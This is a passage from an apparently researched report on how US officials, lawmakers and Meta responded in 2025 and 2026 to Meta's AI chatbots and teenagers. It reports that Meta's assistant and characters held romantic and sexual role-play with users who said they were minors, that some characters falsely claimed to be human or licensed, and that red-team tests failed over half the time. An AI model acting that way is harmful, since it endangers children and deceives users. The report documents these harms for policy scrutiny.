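Alan Wilson of South Carolina led the first group, all Republican attorneys general (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). They relied on The Wall Street Journal's report from the month before and asked Meta six questions. The first four were whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play, whether any such role-play was still available, whether under-18s could use it, and whether it could involve characters that claimed to be under 18. The last two were whether Meta intended to end such role-play for under-18s and with characters that claimed to be under 18.

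The group also complained that Meta's parent guide to generative AI left out companionship and romantic role-play. Meta's own staff were worried about this feature.

The attorneys general cited no tests of their own. In a press release, *Attorney General Alan Wilson leads coalition urging Meta* (2025), Wilson said of the reports that "if these claims are true", Meta was endangering children.

Neither Meta nor the 28 states is known to have published a reply to the question about under-18s. In June 2025, Meta's Content Risk Standards still marked romantic conversations with children as acceptable. If Meta disclosed this, the states knew about the permission two months before Reuters revealed it. If Meta replied that minors had no access to romantic role-play, its answer would be hard to reconcile with its own rules.

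The group did not ask for test results. Meta's red-teaming results, which showed failure rates of more than half, were dated 6 June, four days before the reply was due. If the group had asked about testing, the states might have received the results eight months before New Mexico's expert described them in court.

### August: the responses to the leaked rules

Reuters' story on the Content Risk Standards, published on 14 August, drew a faster response. The next day Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, opened an investigation. Hawley (2025) wanted to know who had approved the rules, how long they had applied and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards.

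He demanded every draft of the rules, specifications for Meta's filters, red-team reports and incident logs that mentioned minors, and any warnings prepared for senior leaders. He also asked what Meta does when it doesn't know a user's age. The answers could have shown whether each failure came from the rules, the model, the filters or the age on file.

Hawley also told Meta to preserve relevant messages, including those on personal devices used for work. That instruction had more force than the rest of the letter because destroying evidence to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime.

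BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, reports in *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* that Meta turned over some material but missed the deadline for the full set, and that Hawley then raised the possibility of subpoenas. The subcommittee is not known to have issued a subpoena to Meta or to have published what it received.

On 18 August, Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, who had signed the May letter, announced an investigation of AI Studio and Character.AI. It focused on whether the companies had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools and misled users about their privacy. These concerns were closer to 404 Media's findings about therapist characters than to the reports of romance with minors.

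Paxton's choice of subject made legal sense because consumer-protection law forbids false claims to customers, and a character that invents a licence number makes one. A romantic reply to a 14-year-old may be much worse, but it is harder to describe as a false claim. The state would have to show that Meta had promised parents something different, as New Mexico later did for the dangers of Facebook and Instagram in general. Texas is not known to have announced any result from its inquiry into AI Studio.

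Ten senators followed a day later with 11 questions, in a letter released by Senator Schatz's office (2025). Eight were Democrats, and the two Republicans were Hawley and Katie Britt of Alabama. They asked Meta to commit to keeping its chatbots from attempting romantic relationships with children, and to explain what it had changed in its policies during 2025. They also asked for the maximum time under-18s should spend with a chatbot, and whether Meta would stop targeting advertisements at them. They argued that Meta earns more when people stay longer, so it has a financial reason to offer a child a chatbot girlfriend.

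The attorneys general wrote again on 25 August, when 44 of them, from both parties, sent a letter to companies across the AI industry. They used Meta's rules as their main example and warned that they would hold the other companies responsible for knowingly harming children. The letter did not request documents, so it could not produce findings, but it may matter in a later lawsuit because a company that received it will struggle to argue that it had not been warned of the risk.

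### September: Markey, the FTC and the Senate hearing

Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the characters on 27 September 2023, the day Meta announced them. He wrote to Zuckerberg that the company was "rushing out a product prematurely" without considering young people. He asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots and to disclose any research on how chatbots affected them socially and emotionally.

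Meta replied a month later. According to Markey (2025), Meta policy executive Kevin Martin confirmed that the company trained its models on teenagers' conversations and called it "imperative" to learn from teenagers as well as adults. Markey complained that Meta had ignored his question about research, and concluded in his new letter that the company was either hiding such research or not doing any.

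Markey repeated both requests in September 2025 and added questions about the Content Risk Standards, including whether red teamers used the document. The answer would help in interpreting Meta's failure rates.

He wanted Meta to bar minors from both the assistant and the characters until it could show that they were safe. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters, but it kept the assistant open to them. No public evidence links that decision to his letter, and Meta is not known to have replied in writing to his new questions.

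Three days after Markey wrote, the FTC voted 3-0 to send its orders. FTC (2025) lists seven recipients: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how the companies approve characters, test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits, make money from users' engagement and use personal information from conversations. It did not name the report or death that had prompted the inquiry.

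The orders were part of a study, not an enforcement case, as Lennett (2025) noted in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. Meta therefore had to answer them but was not accused of anything. The FTC could still use what it learned to open a case later.

The FTC is not known to have published any findings from its chatbot study by late 2026. This is slow but not unusual, since the agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. In September 2026 the FTC was also investigating AI companies over wider risks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, but there is no sign that the chatbot study led to that investigation.

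ETCentric's *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry* links the FTC's orders to the parental controls that Meta announced five weeks later. The orders may well have helped prompt the controls, but Meta was also answering senators and attorneys general that autumn, and the effect of each can't be determined from the timing.

On 16 September, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on harm from chatbots. Three parents testified, all about products from companies other than Meta. Megan Garcia's son had died by suicide after long conversations with Character.AI chatbots, and Matthew Raine's son had died after confiding in ChatGPT. *ICYMI* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, identifies the third parent only as Jane Doe. She said her son began to harm himself within months of downloading Character.AI.

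Torney gave most of the evidence about Meta, presenting Common Sense Media's test conversations. He testified that Meta AI was on by default for teenagers and that nobody could turn it off. Zuckerberg had declined an invitation to appear, so senators could not ask him about the rules.

Two days later, Hawley widened his investigation to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from the senator's office, prints one text for all the letters, and the copy addressed to Meta includes the words "your company's products are responsible." None of the parents had blamed Meta. Senators had enough to investigate in Meta's tests, rules and characters without attributing to it harms that families had linked to its competitors.

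The letter also stated that more than 70% of American children were using AI chatbots. This appears to be based on Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once, wrongly extended to all children and to current use. Markey had quoted the same survey correctly ten days earlier.

In questions attached to *Hawley Letter to Meta*, Hawley (2025) asked for every instance in which Meta's chatbots had encouraged or failed to block self-harm, eating disorders or sexual interactions with young users. He requested the number of users under 18 and their average hours of use, with use between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. counted separately. He also asked how often someone had registered with a birth date that made them under 13 and changed it to an older one within an hour. The answer would give a rough count of children who entered a false birth date after being turned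 away for giving their real one.

Full answers could show how many teenagers received harmful replies, which the journalists' tests and Meta's figure of 0.02% cannot, but no answers are public. None of the eight actions is known to have led to published findings about Meta's chatbots. The most informative official disclosures, the staff messages and the failure rates, came from New Mexico's lawsuit. Hawley had asked for the same kinds of records in August 2025, but New Mexico had a judge who could order Meta to produce them.

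### California's two bills

On 13 October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, and vetoed a stricter one, AB 1064. Both bills covered any company that offers such chatbots in the state.

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Meta's AI characters fit that description. The law requires operators to have a procedure for handling messages about suicide and self-harm, such as referring the user to a crisis line. Axios reports that chatbots must also remind minors every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break.

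SB 243 is weaker on sex and romance. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for users they know are minors, or from directly telling those users to engage in sexual conduct. A character could still play a 14-year-old's boyfriend, so many of the scenes that the Content Risk Standards allowed would have been legal under the law. A teenager with an adult birthday on file may get none of the law's protections for minors.

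SB 243 lets people sue, and Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that they can do so without waiting for a regulator. A family in California whose child received no crisis information could sue the operator, but it would have to show that the breach had injured the child.

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating and engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Common Sense Media sponsored the bill.

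Meta's characters could hardly have passed the bill's "foreseeably capable" test in 2025, because Meta's own staff had easily got them to break the rules. Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought its broad restrictions might amount to a complete ban on minors' use of conversational AI. He was probably right about its effect, if the test excludes a chatbot that fails once in thousands of conversations. Supporters could answer that a company should not offer children a chatbot if it can't rule out sexual conversations with them. The dispute is over how reliable a chatbot must be, and the bill did not specify an acceptable failure rate.

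The veto ended AB 1064, but *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that New York's legislature gave final passage in June 2026 to a bill that would ban companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the federal GUARD Act on 28 October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Under the bill as introduced, typing in a birthday would not count as proof. Chatbots would have to tell users of every age that they are not human and have no professional credentials. The bill would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves.

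The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. K-12 Dive reports that Hawley spoke about the death of Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer. As at the hearing, much of the argument for the bill, which would also apply to Meta, was based on a case involving another company's chatbot.

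Roll Call reports that the vote was 22-0 and that an amendment narrowed the bill. Age checks would no longer apply to general models, only to companion chatbots. The committee also softened a provision that would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that merely posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors.

Under the amended bill, Meta would have to check the age of anyone who wanted to talk to "Big sis Billie" or a user-made character, and turn away everyone under 18. The bill's effect on Meta AI is less certain. Meta AI is a general assistant, but it had also engaged in romantic role-play. Torney told the Senate that a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion when people use it for emotional support. If courts instead looked at a product's main purpose, Meta could close its characters to teenagers and still let them use the assistant.

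The bill's criminal provision also changed. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have used red-teaming results like Meta's as direct evidence of a risk. According to Roll Call, the amended bill covers companies that knowingly provide a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit behaviour. Internal test results could still help to prove knowledge, but that gives companies an incentive to test less so that they know less. A duty to test would reduce this problem.

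### The objections to age limits

The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil-liberties groups and privacy advocates criticised the GUARD Act for overly broad language. A law that is too broad may violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. A ban on sexual role-play with minors resembles the Texas law, but a ban on all AI companions for minors is harder to defend because it would also cover a character that talks to a lonely 16-year-old about football.

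The sponsors answer that they are regulating a product. Hawley called the bill "targeted, tailored", according to PYMNTS, and the committee's amendment made that description more accurate. An early ruling gives the sponsors some support. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage of Garcia's case against Character.AI, that a chatbot's output is speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question in that case.

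Age checks also create a privacy risk for adults, because a company can't identify children without checking adults too. An adult who wants a romantic character may have to give Meta or a contractor an identity document or a face scan, and a leak could connect that person's name with very private conversations. Supporters reply that the bill calls for methods that protect privacy, such as having an outside service confirm only that a user is over 18. This reduces the risk, but users have to trust the outside service.

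The evidence on Meta partly supports age checks, because teenagers can avoid the protections on teen accounts by entering a false birthday. But better checks would not have prevented the sexual role-play on accounts already registered to 13-year-olds.

Other critics worry that children would lose something useful. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans failed on social media and will fail again. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with a patchwork of rules. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights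 group, objects to another federal bill, arguing that families differ and Congress should not choose for them.

These arguments are strong against banning general assistants, which many teenagers use for schoolwork, but weaker against limiting characters whose main attraction is companionship. Narrower safeguards are also possible. OpenAI introduced teen accounts in August 2026 that bar romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user, according to ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026). If such limits work reliably, they would remove much of the danger without taking the chatbot away.

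The sponsors doubt that companies will keep such limits unless a law requires them. Blumenthal told the committee, "I'm done with 'trust us'", according to his office. Meta's long delay over a parental off switch is a good argument for his position. Parental controls also depend on parents knowing that the chatbot exists and having time to manage it, so the children who most need protection may be the least likely to get it that way.

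### Where Congress stood in late 2026

According to Bill Sponsor, the Senate placed the GUARD Act on its calendar on 11 May 2026, making it available for a vote by the full chamber. A House version went to two committees on 30 April, the day it was introduced, according to Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* (2026). Neither chamber is known to have voted on its version since.

On 29 June, the House passed a milder package of online safety measures, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the act would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. This requirement would address the characters that told testers they were real people, but it would not by itself stop a chatbot from flirting with a 13-year-old.

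The package also divided people who wanted stronger rules. Its backers said it set a minimum that states could exceed, while 44 attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. Several senators called it "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots.

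By November, senators were trying to attach child-safety measures to the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes one by Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, that would let more victims of abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. It is unclear how the measure would apply when a chatbot itself sends the sexual messages. By then, Hawley's subcommittee had turned to the gaming platform Roblox. The GUARD Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

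## How Meta changed its chatbots for teenagers

Meta changed its chatbots for teenagers several times between spring 2025 and January 2026. Some changes limited what the chatbots would discuss, and others limited which AI characters teenagers could use. Meta eventually removed teenagers' access to all the characters. Teen accounts kept the Meta AI assistant throughout.

### The spring limits

Before The Wall Street Journal published its article in April 2025, Meta gave teen accounts a version of the assistant without sexual role-play. It also "sharply curbed" explicit conversations in the licensed celebrity voices, according to a passage of the article quoted by 404 Media. The newspaper described the voice limit as general, so it probably also applied to minors using adult accounts, who would not get the teen version.

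With both limits in place, the assistant still played romantic scenes with users who said they were underage. Common Sense Media's testers later got some explicit role-play past the filters on teen accounts.

By 29 April, teen accounts could no longer open AI Studio on Instagram either. Meta did not immediately respond when 404 Media asked about the block, so it is unclear whether the company meant it to last or also applied it in its other apps.

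### The interim changes of August

On 29 August 2025, Meta announced that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers, or have romantic conversations with them. The chatbots would point teenagers to expert resources instead. Meta also limited teen accounts to "a select group of AI characters for now". Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm* reports that the changes would reach teenagers in English-speaking countries over the following few weeks.

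Meta blocked teenagers' access to characters including "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025). The characters still available to them focused on education and creativity. Meta spokeswoman Stephanie Otway called the measures "interim changes". Her colleague Andy Stone also called them temporary while Meta developed longer-term measures, according to Singh's *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report*.

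The limit on characters was the firmer of the two measures, because it did not depend on the model following its training.

Common Sense Media's repeat tests of 12 September came only two weeks into a roll-out that Meta had said would take a few weeks. Some of the test accounts may not have had the changes yet, which makes the results weaker evidence against the new guardrails.

Meta did not say when teenagers who used other languages would get the same protections, and some may have kept using the older version for months.

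### Why Meta limited user-made characters again

The August limit on characters is puzzling because Meta had reportedly barred teen accounts from user-made characters in late 2024 and had closed the AI Studio page to them in April. If nobody under 18 could open those characters, Meta would have had no reason to cut them off in August.

The most likely explanation is that the earlier bar blocked the main way to reach the characters but not the others. 404 Media tested the AI Studio page on Instagram, where people browse and build characters. Its article does not describe any test of characters in the direct-message list, links that friends had shared, or Meta's other apps. Meta's 2026 help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* lists the removal of "entry points to AI Studio" separately from the removal of new chats with characters. That suggests a teenager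 could still chat with characters after losing access to the page.

Meta may also have lifted the April block or applied it inconsistently. In any case, part of the August limit was new, because it covered characters that Meta had made itself, such as "Older bro Zach", and no earlier block had.

Meta is not known to have published a list of the permitted characters. Outsiders therefore can't check whether any user-made ones were among them.

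### The film-rating standard

On 14 October 2025, Meta announced that teen accounts on Instagram would by default show only what a teenager might see in a PG-13 film. PG-13 is an American rating that warns parents some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. Teenagers would need a parent's permission to change the setting. Ortutay reports that Meta applied the same restrictions to AI chats. The company began introducing them in English in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia.

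Meta has since removed the term "PG-13" from its description of the standard. Mosseri and Wang's post on AI safety still carries its original date of 17 October 2025, but Meta reworded it on 16 April 2026 after reaching an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which runs the rating system. In the post, Meta now refers to responses "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+ and parent feedback" and adds that the association does not rate or endorse anything on Instagram. Ortutay's article still uses the original term.

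As the disclaimer shows, Meta set the standard and judged its own compliance. Nobody outside the company checked whether the chatbot's replies would have earned the rating. A film board rates a finished film that is the same for every viewer, whereas a chatbot writes a new scene for each user and gives that user a part in it.

Film ratings are also a poor guide to romance between a chatbot and a child. The Content Risk Standards had accepted a bedroom scene with a high-school student that would fit in many PG-13 films. Meta's separate ban on romantic conversations with teenagers, announced in August, ruled that scene out. Meta later treated the ban as part of the film standard. In its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the default "13+" setting covers sexual and romantic conversations as well as recipes for alcoholic drinks.

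### The parental controls of October

Three days after the film standard, Meta announced controls for parents who supervise a teen account, and said it would introduce them early in 2026. A parent would be able to do three things:

- turn off one-on-one chats with all AI characters
- block particular characters and leave the others available
- see the topics that a teenager discussed with characters and with the assistant

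Parents would not be able to read the conversations or turn off the Meta AI assistant, which Meta wanted to keep available for "helpful information and educational opportunities". The closest alternative was an existing limit on time in the app, which parents could set as low as 15 minutes a day. The limit applied to time spent with chatbots, but also to time spent messaging friends.

Many of the worst replies in the tests had come from Meta's assistant, but the new controls did not let parents remove it from a child's phone. Meta had a reasonable case for treating the assistant differently from the characters, since many teenagers use an assistant for schoolwork and few need a character for it.

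The controls also required a parent to set up supervision first, and characters would stay on unless the parent turned them off. Meta did not say how many teenagers had a supervising parent. In April 2026 it reported that the number in the US had more than doubled in a year, but it still did not give the number.

### The suspension of January 2026

On 23 January 2026, Meta announced in an update to its October post that it was "temporarily pausing" teenagers' access to existing AI characters worldwide, starting in the coming weeks. It had not yet released any of the October controls, so parents never got to use the off switch. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) at first gave the impression that the controls were already available, but Engadget corrected it the same day.

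The suspension covered more teenagers than the parental off switch it replaced, which would have protected only those whose parents knew about it. It applied to every account with a teenager's birthday and to accounts that Meta's age-prediction software classified as a teenager's. Unlike the changes of August and October, it also applied in every country and language.

Adults could still use the characters (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*), and so could teenagers who had given false ages that the software did not detect. Teenagers could also still use the assistant, with the protections Meta had added since the spring.

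The table shows what an account registered to a teenager could reach after each change.

| From | Meta AI assistant | Characters made by Meta | User-made characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Yes, including sexual role-play | Yes | Barred, according to employees, but some routes may have stayed open |
| Spring 2025 | Yes, in a version without sexual role-play | Yes | AI Studio page closed on Instagram; Common Sense Media still described the characters as open |
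| 29 August 2025, over several weeks | Yes, with training to avoid romance, self-harm, suicide and disordered eating | Only a select group | Some barred; unclear whether any stayed in the select group |
| 14 October 2025 | Yes, with the film-rating standard added | Only a small group on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies | Unclear whether any were in the group |
| Weeks after 23 January 2026 | Yes | No | No |

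### Whether the reports caused the changes

Several news organisations linked Meta's changes to the reports about its chatbots. Singh connected the August safeguards to Reuters' story on the internal rules, and Engadget connected the suspension to the accounts of sexual conversations. The evidence of a direct link is strong for the early changes but weaker for the later ones.

In the spring, Meta itself linked its changes to The Wall Street Journal's findings, saying in response that it had "now taken additional measures". The newspaper had also seen Meta alter the assistant while its reporters were still working on the article.

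The August changes match the reports in timing and content. Meta announced them 15 days after Reuters published the rules and one day after Common Sense Media published its tests. They dealt with romance, which the rules had allowed, and with suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, where the testers had found the worst replies. Stone said the safeguards were already rolling out, so Meta had probably begun the work before the tests appeared. It may have started when Reuters' questions led it to remove the passages on romance with children from its rules.

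By October, Meta faced pressure from regulators and legislators as well as the press. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered Meta to answer questions about its chatbots five weeks before Meta announced the controls, and a Senate subcommittee had held a hearing. Governor Newsom signed California's chatbot law on 13 October, the day before Meta announced the film standard. Meta could not have designed the standard overnight, so the signing did not prompt it, but the company had known for months that legislators were considering limits.

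Josh Golin, who runs the child-advocacy group Fairplay, told the Associated Press that Meta's announcements were about "forestalling legislation that Meta doesn't want to see" and reassuring worried parents. He was responding to the film standard, before Meta announced the parental controls, but his argument applies to both. Golin campaigns for such legislation, so he was inclined to see the announcements that way, and he offered no inside evidence of Meta's reasons.

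Mosseri and Wang wrote instead that Meta designed its protections around parents' consistent worries about who their teenagers interact with, what they see and whether they spend their time well. But parents presumably had the same worries in early 2024, when, according to an employee's message, the leaders of Meta's generative AI group refused to let them turn the chatbots off. An off switch needs no new technology, so technical progress probably doesn't explain why Meta changed its mind. The main differences by October 2025 were the public reports, the official inquiries that followed them, and the behaviour of competitors such as OpenAI, which had announced its own parental controls that year.

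Meta's August statements are the best evidence that the reports contributed to the October controls. Stone and Otway had both said that the August restrictions were temporary and that longer-term measures would follow, and the controls were the first such measures Meta announced for its characters. If the reports prompted the August changes, they also helped to prompt the controls. The officials had relied on the journalists' findings, so it makes little sense to credit either the press or the officials alone.

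The reason for the suspension is less clear. Meta's spokeswoman Sophie Vogel said the company was developing a new version of its characters for both adults and teenagers and did not want to build the parental controls twice. Her statement appears in *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*, a Verge article reprinted by Ammon News. Meta also told TechCrunch that parents wanted more insight into their teenagers' chats with characters and more control over them.

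Vogel's reason explains why Meta did not build controls for the old characters, but not why Meta removed teenagers' access to them before the new version was ready. Teenagers had been using the restricted set without the new controls since August, and Meta could have left that arrangement in place.

Meta had told parents to expect the controls early in 2026, which may have made it awkward to postpone them while keeping the characters open to teenagers. Doing so would have meant admitting that a safety feature was late, whereas closing the characters to teenagers left parents with nothing to switch off.

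The coming trials are another plausible reason. New Mexico's case was due before a jury on 2 February, ten days after the announcement, and Fine Day Radio's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* notes that a trial in Los Angeles was due the following week. Chatbots were not central to either case, but New Mexico had Meta's internal messages about them, and Meta was trying to keep the subject out of that trial. A company in that position would benefit from being able to say that teenagers could no longer use the characters, including if it lost and a judge had to decide what changes to order.

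Oreskovic writes that Meta disclosed the suspension "quietly", on a Friday, in an update to a three-month-old post. This is some evidence against a simple publicity motive, since a company hoping to impress future jurors would probably have publicized the change more. It is weaker evidence against a legal motive, because a lawyer can cite a change in court whether or not the public noticed it.

The reports probably led to the suspension only indirectly, by pressuring Meta to promise controls that it then failed to deliver on time. They had been public for months, so they can't explain why the suspension came in late January. The trials fit the date better, but no public document shows that Meta acted because of them.

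### What Meta added in 2026

In April 2026, Meta released part of what it had promised. According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), supervising parents in the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and Brazil could see the topics their teenager had raised with the Meta AI assistant in the previous seven days. The company planned to offer this worldwide within weeks. The tool worked in Facebook, Messenger and Instagram, and it covered only the assistant because teenagers no longer had access to the AI characters. A topic would appear even if Meta AI had refused to answer.

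Parents learn little from the list of topics. According to Meta's help page, they see at most ten, and teenagers can see the same list. Each topic is broad, and if a teenager asks about one part of it, the parent sees every part. For example, "Relationships" covers friendships, families, couples and "interactions with AI". Meta's example of a question under this topic is about a friend whose older siblings ignore him. A parent who sees the topic can't tell whether a child asked how to comfort a friend or told the chatbot that she loved it. "Health and Well-being" also combines different subjects, including physical health and substance use.

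The topic lists are deliberately vague, because a teenager who knows that a parent can read every message may stop asking about embarrassing but important things. Meta also worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center to write questions that parents could use to start a conversation. Fairplay objected that the tool makes parents responsible for safety instead of the platform, according to Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking*. The objection is fair if the topic lists are the main protection, but weaker if they supplement a chatbot that behaves well by default, as Meta said they do.

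On 16 July, Meta introduced alerts that notify the parent supervising a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager's chat with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. A separate AI system flags the chat, and a person reviews it before Meta sends an alert. When the teenager's intent is ambiguous, the reviewer is supposed to send the alert. The alerts began in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to extend them to supervising parents worldwide by the end of the year.

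Human review should prevent some false alarms, which could frighten a family or make a teenager stop confiding in anyone. But it takes time, and reviewers can't catch a risky chat that the software never flagged. Meta did not publish the share of risky chats that the system misses or the usual delay before an alert. The company was still building a way to contact emergency services when a chat with Meta AI suggested an immediate danger to someone's life. It had made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services the year before, based on activity on Facebook and Instagram.

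Meta also reconsidered how its assistant should reply to a teenager in distress. In August 2025 it decided to train its chatbots not to discuss the teenager's distress and to refer them elsewhere. By July 2026 it had asked more than 75 clinicians to review replies to hundreds of prompts, and was using their advice to make Meta AI acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly. A refusal is safer than bad advice, but a suicidal 14-year-old may experience it as rejection. The change suggests that Meta had come to see this as a drawback of its interim fix.

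On the same day, Meta extended a stricter setting called Limited Content to Meta AI. Meta had announced the setting for Instagram the previous October. If a parent chooses it, Meta AI declines a wider range of requests.

Fairplay called the alerts "a step in the right direction" but doubted that they would work. Fairplay's *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026) cites the group's earlier finding that two-thirds of the safety tools for Instagram's teen accounts were ineffective or did not exist. That finding concerned other tools, but it is a good reason to test the alerts before relying on them. The group also accused Meta of designing Meta AI and its characters to create "toxic emotional attachment". It called for a law requiring chatbots to be safe by design, and had helped two members of Congress draft such a bill. By July, teen accounts could no longer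 open the characters, so the complaint about the characters applied mainly to teenagers whose false ages Meta had not detected.

Larry Magid, who runs the online-safety organisation ConnectSafely and had urged Meta to introduce the alerts, welcomed them. He thought they struck the right balance between a teenager's privacy and a parent's need to know. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) notes that OpenAI had announced parental notifications the year before.

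On 5 October, Meta extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Until then, teenagers could keep questions off the topic list by asking them in that app. Hutchinson reports that parents can now see a week's topics from the app and apply the Limited Content setting to it. Meta did not list WhatsApp among the apps covered by the April tool.

### Whether the characters have returned

As of early October 2026, Meta had not announced that teenagers could use AI characters again. In January, the company gave no date for the new version and told TechCrunch only that teenagers' characters would stick to topics such as sports and education and come with parental controls. Teenagers were already limited to those topics before the suspension, so the parental controls would be the main change for them.

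Nearly a year after the October 2025 announcement, parents had received one of the three promised controls, and it covered only the Meta AI assistant. The other two, an off switch for the AI characters and blocks on single characters, had no use because teenagers could not chat with the characters. None of the tools that Meta announced in April, July and October 2026 lets a parent turn off Meta AI.

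Meta closed AI Studio to new characters in August 2026, for adults as well as teenagers. This fits Vogel's statement that the company was replacing the old characters, but it could also mean that Meta was losing interest in them.

The settlement with the attorneys general would not stop Meta from bringing the characters back. The terms Meta (2026) lists include a promise to keep teenagers in the 13+ content setting by default. Meta also applies that setting to its assistant, but the list does not make clear whether the promise covers chatbots.

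In New Mexico, however, if the court's order survives Meta's appeal, Meta could return characters to teen accounts only if it prevents every romantic interaction between them and teenagers. The First Judicial District Court also barred Meta from weakening its minimum protections for teenagers in the state during the order's five-year term, unless the state agrees in writing or the court allows it. Judge Biedscheid did not mention the suspension of teenagers' access to characters in his ruling on chatbots, so Meta and the state could disagree about whether it is one of those protections.
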